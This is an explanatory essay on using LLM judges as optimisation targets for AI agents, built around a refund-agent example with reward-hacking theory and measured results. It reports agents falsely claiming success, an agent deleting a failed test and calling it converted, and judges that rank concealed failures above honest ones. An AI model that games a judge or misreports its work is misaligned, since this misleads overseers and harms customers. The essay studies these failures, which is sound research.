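# Can an LLM judge of agent outputs be trusted as an optimisation target when the ground truth is checked only separately?

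## Background on judges, optimisers and separate tests

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the work of another AI system. Developers adopted them because human grading is slow and does not scale. Many now also use the scores to decide how to change the system being graded. This is common with AI agents, because the real test of an agent's work is often too slow, expensive or risky to run after every change. Developers tune the agent to raise the judge's score, and someone checks only later, by other means, whether it has become better at the job.

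An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, together with the program and prompts that run it. A developer who rewrites the prompts or the code therefore changes the agent, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent handles refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, asks the customer to confirm, calls a tool that writes the refund into the order database, and signs off politely. The trajectory is the full record of that run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent writes that a flight is booked, the outcome still depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.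 The refund agent's outcome is correct if the database shows the right amount refunded on the right order, or no refund where the policy forbids one.

In each round of the loop, a version of the agent handles a batch of requests, usually from simulated customers, and a judge reads and scores each trajectory. An optimiser, which is any procedure that uses the score to choose or change the agent, then keeps whatever raised the average score for the next round. The developer compares the database with its correct state only after the last round. If J is the judge's score for a trajectory and R is the true outcome, the optimiser raises the average of J, while the developer wants a higher average of R, which is not used in the loop.

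*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public test with this kind of separate check. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to work on a retail database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. Each of the 115 retail tasks has a list, hidden from the agent, of the database changes that a correct run makes. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will settle for either the return or the exchange, whichever saves more money, and asks how much each would save. A run passes only if the bottle's return is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain both correct figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The check doesn't otherwise restrict the wording of the conversation.

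An LLM judge's verdict can differ from that of a database check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. The conversation ended smoothly and the judge passed it, but the database comparison failed it. Across the paper's 2,160 runs, the two verdicts matched 56.2% of the time.

The separate check also has faults. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can leave the database correct and still break the policy, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports that some of the benchmark's tasks remain unsolvable or have no single right answer even after revisions. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark because it found a policy loophole that served the customer better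 than the expected answer. "True outcome" therefore means the check that the judge stands in for, which is not always an accurate measure of quality.

### Forms of judge

The simplest judge reads one trajectory and returns a number or a pass/fail verdict. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model call to produce a verdict, a grade between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. The prompt contains the agent's actions, the tool results and the customer's replies, but never the correct final database.

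A pairwise judge sees two trajectories for the same request and picks the better one, so it doesn't have to define what a score such as 0.7 means. Its choice doesn't show whether either attempt was good, since a judge can prefer one failed refund to another.

A rubric splits the verdict into written criteria. Anthropic's example for a refund task covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and kept to what the policy tool returned. In the same example, code checks test whether the refund has gone through and whether the amount was at most 100. Anthropic's guide recommends using a separate judge call for each dimension and regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

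A reward model is a judge that has learned its scoring from examples. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe. Training data consist of pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better, and the model learns a score r such that the probability of A beating B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every output for one prompt does not change the result. This training therefore does not by itself make scores comparable across different customers' requests.

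### What the optimiser does with the score

Picking the best of n attempts leaves the agent unchanged. The agent tries the same request n times, the judge scores each attempt, and the highest-scoring one is used. For refunds, the attempts must run on copies of the database, or the customer would receive several refunds. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one attempt is good, but also that the judge overrates a bad one.

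Search over prompts and programs edits the text and code around a model with fixed weights. *Agent-GWO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of agents that differ in prompt and sampling settings, and uses the top three to guide the rewriting of the others. It ranks agents by accuracy where right answers exist. For other tasks, it uses a judge's scores, weighted 0.5 for logic, 0.2 for creativity and 0.3 for completeness, with the weights calibrated on 200 human-labelled samples. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) uses a code-writing model to rewrite the agent's program. A rewrite replaces the current best only if its mean judge score over all the tasks is higher, and the true rewards are revealed for audit after the search ends.

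Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The agent attempts many tasks, the judge's scores serve as rewards, and each update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) lists providing these rewards among the main uses of LLM judges. Training can involve thousands of scored attempts, so even a rare quirk in the judge's scoring can influence the agent many times.

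### Why the true outcome stays outside the loop

Ground truth is usually checked only separately because of cost and delay. Human studies are expensive and slow, and Anthropic notes that an A/B test, which splits real customers between two versions of the agent, needs days or weeks to give a clear result. The searches in *JET* ran for forty rounds, which would take about nine months at one week per A/B test, even with only one candidate per round.

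Checking an agent's true outcome can also cause harm. In a live service the environment is the production system, and Quinn and colleagues give issuing a refund as an example of a probe that nobody should run merely to grade an agent. A half-finished refund agent would have to pay out real money to produce its true outcome.

Developers sometimes withhold the true outcome even when it is available, so that they have a clean test at the end. Repeated evaluation on one test leaks information about it into design decisions, even if no test item enters the training data; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. A refund team that consulted the correct databases after each round would be tuning its agent to those particular customers. Withholding the true reward also lets an experimenter measure how useful a judge is, because a search that never saw the true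 reward cannot have improved it by optimising for it directly.

Formal mathematics is the opposite case. In the language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof. The check harms nobody and doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds, so it can run inside the optimisation loop after every attempt. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean containing an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within about a day, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's expert-vetted library states it, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

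Even a proof checker establishes only whether the code proves the formal statement, and a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The same post reports that for around 38 of 290 AI-produced results, the accompanying Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. The checkers have had bugs too. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026 and the worry that AI agents might exploit one instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had seen no agent try this unasked. The remedy was a checker with its own formal proof of soundness, and checkers of that kind were among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

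No check this strong exists for refunds, where someone has to write down the correct final database for each request. τ-bench ran every retail task more than forty times to find instructions that allowed more than one outcome. Requests from real customers don't come with a correct final database to check against.

### A measure and a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its general wording, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts.

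Suppose a judge scores the refund agent by its closing message, and the developer tests the judge on 1,000 recorded trajectories. In 700, the refund went through and the agent confirmed it. In 280, the refund tool returned an error and the agent reported the failure. In the remaining 20, the tool failed but the agent said it had issued the refund. The judge is an excellent measure of this agent, since it is right in 980 cases, an accuracy of 98%, and its average score is 0.72 against a true success rate of 0.70.

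An optimiser tries two new prompts. The first adds an instruction to correct the order number after an error and try again. This raises true success to 0.95, and the agent admits the remaining failures. The second adds an instruction to end every conversation by confirming the refund, which leaves true success at 0.70. The judge scores the first prompt at 0.95 and the second at 1.00, so the optimiser keeps the second. The judge is right on only 70% of the new agent's trajectories, although the judge itself has not changed. The 98% figure was for the old agent's trajectories, where the closing messages were nearly always honest.

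An optimisation target therefore has to meet a stricter standard than a measure of existing outputs, because it must be right about outputs that do not exist yet and that the optimiser will pick for their high scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a reward model's measured accuracy can mislead because benchmarks test it on a fixed set of outputs, while training applies it only to what the current model produces. How useful a benchmark score is also seems to depend on the optimiser. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark tracked results well when the reward model only picked among several attempts. In reinforcement learning, the top-scoring reward model was not a safe choice, because results could drop sharply when it came from a different model lineage than the model being trained.

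The shift in outputs can be large. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as length, citations and legal vocabulary. The model's answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. Over some 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. That proxy was crude, and a capable LLM judge should reward padding less. But in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models that answer questions from retrieved documents on simple word-overlap versions of the criteria LLM judges apply, and the models learned to copy the documents. A judge without the right answers would rate such copying as highly faithful. On a set of medical questions, the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, against 0.51 before training. Because the training reward only imitated a judge's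 criteria, the result is better evidence that those criteria can diverge from correctness than of what a full judge would have accepted.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) concludes that, in general, an optimiser amplifies the initial defects in a judge's signal and discovers others. This tendency is well supported, but it does not hold in every run. In *JET*, the best judge-guided search more than doubled a true reward that it had no access to. A judge can also work as a target without scoring accurately. Teng and colleagues note that their search depends on the order in which the judge ranks candidate programs. A judge that scored every trajectory 0.2 too high would still choose correctly, whereas one with a tiny average error could reverse two close candidates.

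Before leaving the refund agent to such a loop, a developer would want answers to three questions. Among the versions the optimiser can reach, does a higher judge score tend to mean more correct refunds? How long does this remain true as the attempts, search rounds or training steps add up? How would the developer know that it had stopped being true, when the judge's score is still rising and only a few databases have a known correct state?

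## When a higher score means a better result

A higher judge score means more correct refunds only if whatever raised the score also improved the true outcome. This can fail in several ways, some far more harmful than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

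Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. An agent version with a very high score is probably good, but the judge has probably also overrated it, so its true quality tends to be lower than its score. Write J = R + X, where J is the judge score, R the true outcome and X an error with mean zero that doesn't depend on R. If R and X both follow normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true outcome at a score of j is

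m + (j − m) × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(X)),

where m is the average of R. Suppose the true success rates of different refund agents average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. A version that scores 80% then has an expected success rate of 70 + 10 × 16/25 = 76.4%. For a score of 85%, the figure is 79.6%. Both versions fall short of their scores, but the developer still does best to keep the higher scorer.

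Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the agent outside the range in which the score tracked the truth. Sometimes the judge relies on a simplification that was good enough for ordinary outputs. Suppose the judge's score is L, the length of the agent's explanation in hundreds of words, while the true benefit to the customer is L − 0.25L². In recorded conversations with at most 40 words of explanation, the score and the benefit differ by at most 0.04. But the benefit peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400, while the score keeps rising. In other cases, the relationship between the score and the truth changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that under-reads winds beyond its design limit. A judge that reads only the first fifty messages of a conversation would have a similar boundary at the fiftieth message.

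Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the earlier refund example, closing confirmations accompanied successful refunds because the agent made the refund and then reported it. Instructing the agent to confirm every refund produced the confirmation without the refund. Intervening on a common cause of higher scores and better results can also make a judge's scores less useful for comparing versions. An instruction to check each order number twice might improve both the refunds and the conversations, but once every version follows it, the remaining differences in score come from other things and may have little to do with refunds.

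Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A dishonest customer who knows what the judge looks for could steer the conversation so that a forbidden refund seems justified. The agent can also be that party. If training rewards it for the judge's score, it may find a cause of high scores that the developer didn't think to vary, such as a note in the trajectory claiming a supervisor approved the refund. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them.

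### Unhackable proxies

Ideally, a judge's score could never rise while the true outcome fell. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Write J(A) for agent A's average judge score and R(A) for its average true outcome. A judge is hackable over a set of agents if the set contains some A and B with

J(A) < J(B) and R(A) > R(B).

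If there is no such pair, the judge is unhackable. The judge in the earlier refund example is hackable, because it scored the instruction to confirm every refund above the more useful instruction to retry after errors.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy may choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a judge is unhackable in only two cases, provided the true reward itself distinguishes between policies. Either the judge gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or it ranks all policies in exactly the true order, which makes it as good a guide as the true reward.

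Random mixtures are what make the condition so strict. Take three refund agents:

| Agent | True outcome | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The judge is unhackable over these three agents because its only ordering mistake is a tie. Adding a fourth agent that behaves like Careful on a random 10% of requests and like Careless on the rest makes the judge hackable. The new agent's judge score is 0.63, higher than Average's 0.60, but its true outcome is 0.54, lower than Average's 0.70. Skalse and colleagues extend the argument to policies that randomise at each step. They also show that considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent the problem, since both sets still contain a continuous range of mixtures.

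For any finite list of policies with at least two that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. They construct this proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, before any pair has reversed order.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that a small change can make a proxy hackable. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. Over these eight choices, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning both other rooms, which is truly worth more.

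A developer choosing among twenty fixed prompts is therefore in a better position than one using reinforcement learning, which can adjust the probability of every action. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists for the twenty prompts, and the developer's judge may not be one. The definition is also very strict, because a pair counts against the judge even if the optimiser would never have found the better agent. Skalse and colleagues stress that hacking may not occur even when a proxy is hackable. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

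*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker standard. It defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and ending with a lower true reward than that policy achieves. If the base agent gets 70% of refunds right, an optimised agent that gets 65% right is reward hacking. The agent that always confirms refunds is not, because it stays at 70%. This standard identifies when optimisation makes an agent worse, but an agent can meet it without improving at all.

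### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. Tumour progression, for instance, can stand in for death from cancer. In 1989 Prentice proposed a formal criterion for when this is legitimate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The main condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. In simplified symbols, with T for the true endpoint, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment,

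P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. For the refund agent, S is the judge's verdict and Z is the version of the agent. With the original prompt, the judge passed 720 trajectories, of which 700 (97%) were correct. With the instruction to confirm every refund, only 70% of passed trajectories were correct. The criterion fails because the chance that a passed trajectory is correct depends on the version.

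The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a surrogate that misled doctors. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, and CAST tested whether doing so would save lives. According to the registry record, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the investigators first gave patients the drugs openly and randomised only those who responded, so treatment had already worked by the surrogate measure in the patients they compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's summary of the final report. Arrhythmias caused about two-thirds of the deaths. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in 1991, again because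 of excess deaths.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. This can happen when the treatment also harms the outcome directly, or when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

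A small model of the refund agent combines both causes. Let S now stand for how simple a request is, and P for how polished the agent's messages are, with S and P varying independently. Suppose polish takes the place of policy checks, so that

J = S + P and R = S − 0.5P.

If S has a variance of 4 and P a variance of 1, the correlation between J and R is 0.76, which makes the judge look fairly reliable. But the optimiser can't make customers' requests simpler. It can only add polish, each unit of which raises the judge score by 1 and lowers the true outcome by 0.5. Among attempts at the same request, S is constant and the correlation is −1, so the high overall correlation comes entirely from differences between requests.

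The paradox can also arise when a treatment helps the surrogate in some patients and affects the true outcome in others. Suppose a new prompt raises the judge's score by 0.10 on each of 80 easy requests, where the refund was already correct. On each of 20 disputed requests, it lowers the score by 0.20, and it turns five correct refunds among them into wrong ones. The average score rises by 0.04 even though the success rate falls by five percentage points.

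Prentice's condition does not protect against these problems, even when the data satisfy it. The condition compares patients who happen to have the same surrogate value, and *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that this is not equivalent to setting the surrogate experimentally. Factors that affect both the surrogate and the final outcome can distort the comparison. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

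A more direct test checks across many trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually correlate with the outcome across individual patients, but the effects of treatments on the two correlate less often. The paper quotes Fleming and DeMets's warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." For an agent, the equivalent test compares changes in J with changes in R over many past edits. The judge in the refund example fails this test, since the confirmation instruction raised J by more than the retry instruction did, but only the retry instruction raised R. Even a strong correlation between effects doesn't rule out the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the risk remains when true effects are close to zero, as they may be for many small prompt edits.

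Surrogates can still be useful. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes blood pressure as a well-established marker for cardiovascular disease, though it also discusses rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose but later left the European market. A valid surrogate can also reveal effects that the true endpoint is too rare or noisy to show. In simulated cancer-screening trials, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found a 76% chance of detecting an effect on a valid surrogate, compared with 37% for deaths. A single trial with a significant result on the surrogate but not on deaths therefore doesn't prove the surrogate invalid. For the same reason, a small test of refunds that fails to confirm a gain in judge score is weak evidence against the judge.

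### The tails of the judge's errors

Suppose the judge's errors are random and independent of the true outcome. Whether ever stricter selection still helps then depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse both light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential decay, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Normal distributions have light tails, while distributions that fall off as a power of x have heavy ones.

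Take a refund agent that is right on half its attempts, with R = 1 for a correct refund and R = 0 for a wrong one. The optimiser keeps only attempts whose score J = R + X exceeds a threshold t. A correct attempt needs an error above t − 1 to get through, and a wrong one needs an error above t, so

P(correct | J > t) = P(X > t − 1) / (P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)).

The table compares a normally distributed error, with standard deviation 1, to a heavy-tailed error, with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

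| Threshold t | Correct, normal error | Correct, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |

Stricter selection keeps helping when the error is normally distributed, but when the error is heavy-tailed, moderate selection works very well and extreme selection returns the agent almost to its original 50% success rate. At a threshold of 100, almost every attempt that passes does so because of a huge error. A correct attempt needs an error above 99 to pass, which is only about 3% more common than the error above 100 that an incorrect attempt needs, so being correct hardly improves an attempt's chance of passing.

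Kwa and colleagues prove the general versions, which assume that the error is independent of R. As selection becomes ever stricter, the expected true outcome returns to its starting average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than R's. It grows without limit if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and R has no upper limit.

A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can't make arbitrarily large errors, so this failure cannot occur in its pure form, but selecting for higher scores can still stop helping. If half the attempts are correct, and the judge gives the top mark to all of those and to 10% of the failures, 91% of top-scoring attempts are correct, and no stricter threshold can raise that share.

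Developers who train an agent on a judge's score often limit how far it may move from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the new one with probability P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the starting agent offers a refund in 10% of cases and the new one in 50%, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Training maximises the average judge score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

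This penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose the starting agent's scores follow the 1/x³ tail above. A new agent that scores above 1,000 on 0.5% of runs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 7.5 with a divergence of only 0.07 nats. One that scores above a million on 0.0005% of runs raises it by the same amount with a divergence of 0.00014 nats. If R itself has light tails, such a small divergence can barely change the average true outcome. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for an arbitrarily high score with no true gain. They prove that such agents exist, but not that training will find them. They also show that when errors are independent and light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises the true outcome without limit, again assuming that R has no ceiling.

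To see which case real judges resemble, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on up to 30,000 sequences of tokens per test. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An adversarial search also found no way to raise the average score much with little KL divergence. A model that produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the results may not hold for other judges.

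Light-tailed judge errors don't ensure that a higher score means a better result if the errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine a judge that is accurate on very good and very bad outputs but makes large, light-tailed random errors on middling ones, with an average error of zero at every level of quality. Under strict selection, nearly all the selected outputs are overrated middling ones. In their example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge errs only on outputs within 1 of the average. They say the true quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets stricter, but it should approach 1, because an output at the top of the middling range needs a smaller error to reach the threshold. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops improving true quality.

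*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The independent errors above produce at worst the weak kind, since the true outcome falls back to its starting level but no lower. The refund agent that gains polish by skipping policy checks illustrates the strong kind.

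### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a gold judge with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's preferences, then optimised GPT-3-era models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

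Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and judge. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. They guessed the first curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

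If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward is d − 0.25d². Its slope is 1 − 0.5d, so it peaks at d = 2, where KL = 4 and n is about 147.

| Attempts n | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, best-of-n with ten attempts yields 83% of the possible gain, and going past the optimum to 1,000 attempts loses only 5% of it. The whole gain does not disappear until d = 4, which would take about 24 million attempts.

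For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, that gives d = 2.72, or a KL of 7.4 nats. These distances can't be compared across the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, but reached a higher peak gold score when the methods were compared at equal proxy scores. A KL limit that suits one optimiser may therefore be badly wrong for another.

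Gao and colleagues link the coefficients a mainly to regressional Goodhart and b mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the error had been only independent and normal, the gold score would have kept rising, so something else must have caused the fall. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from their theorems. The reward models they tested had light tails, so they suspect that the decline comes from errors that depend on quality. Neither explanation covers adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can. Their models also wrote single responses rather than acting over many steps with tools.

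Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy judge on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple rule for the effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule. Let M be the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the judge, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. In their model, the average true gain is at most

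σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality: the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nobody can do better than pick the best of those. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of N outputs has a reward about σ√(2 log N) above average.

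Once K reaches roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use. A developer with little preference data should therefore stop early, and one with more can go further, though only slightly in terms of KL. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit from 5.3 to 9.9 nats and the largest possible gain from 3.3σ to 4.4σ. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, the useful number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the data. If the peak in the invented case above moved in step with log M, doubling the comparisons would shift it from 147 attempts to about 296.

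Aouad and colleagues tested the data side of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let each choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two was better for that proxy. With noise-free preferences, the √(log M) formula fitted better for both larger proxies. Growth is slow under either formula, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

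These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on setting K comes from the theory. The theory explains why true reward has a ceiling better than why it then declines. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy score equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further can't lower the average true reward. Real proxies lack this property, and the decline comes from errors that the theory doesn't describe. The tests also used selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning instead of actual training, and a model supplied the preferences.

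The rule is hardest to apply to a general-purpose language model that a developer has prompted to judge. The model brings knowledge from its earlier training, and the developer has no count of comparisons from which to calculate a safe K. For the refund agent, the developer would have to find the peak by checking databases.

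## What the judge can see of the agent's work

A judge can score only the evidence it is given. If two runs of the refund agent produce identical evidence, the judge has no basis for scoring them differently, even if one refund went through and the other failed. The judge in the earlier example read only closing messages, and the instruction to confirm every refund removed the differences between them. If the 300 false confirmations use the same words as the 700 true ones, even the most capable model can only accept all 1,000 or reject them all.

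Developers can show a judge much more than the closing message, but each kind of evidence leaves some failures out.

| What the judge reads | A failure it can miss entirely |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The refund tool returned an error, but the agent reports success |
| Transcript | The tool reported success, but the database did not change |
| Files and diffs | A new web page looks better but drives customers away |
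| Final system state | The agent issued the refund before the customer agreed to it |

### The final answer

A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (2026) creates such faults. A script handles a simulated support request correctly, then a program alters one step and replays the run, so every faulty run has a correct version for comparison. In one pair with identical replies, the judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged both runs, while a judge that read the individual steps flagged only the faulty one.

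The reply is also the agent's own account of its work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls it a false success when an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's state shows otherwise. The study covers 9,876 public runs on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended in a false success. The share was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani identified false successes from the wording of closing messages, and human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of 200 failed runs.

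False successes made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the system. An independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with one, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

Serious cases seem rarer in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) used a judge to search about 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, meaning overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Both figures are shares of all sessions, and Advani's false successes come to 6% by the same measure. Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or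 had significant consequences, and the judge could not catch a false claim that nothing in the transcript contradicted.

In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then listed the tests as converted. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so a judge with the whole transcript could discover it.

### The transcript

A transcript adds the tool calls and their results. If the refund tool returned an error, the transcript shows it, but judges often fail to act on it. Advani tested five judges on 295 runs and measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as less successful than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Advani tried prompts with checklists and step-by-step instructions, and also transcripts with the closing message or all of the agent's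 own words removed. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message.

The judges did even worse at telling false successes from honest failures, in which the agent admits that it could not do the task. Their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the agent that falsely claimed success above the one that admitted failure. An optimiser using those ratings would favour agents that conceal their failures. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better.

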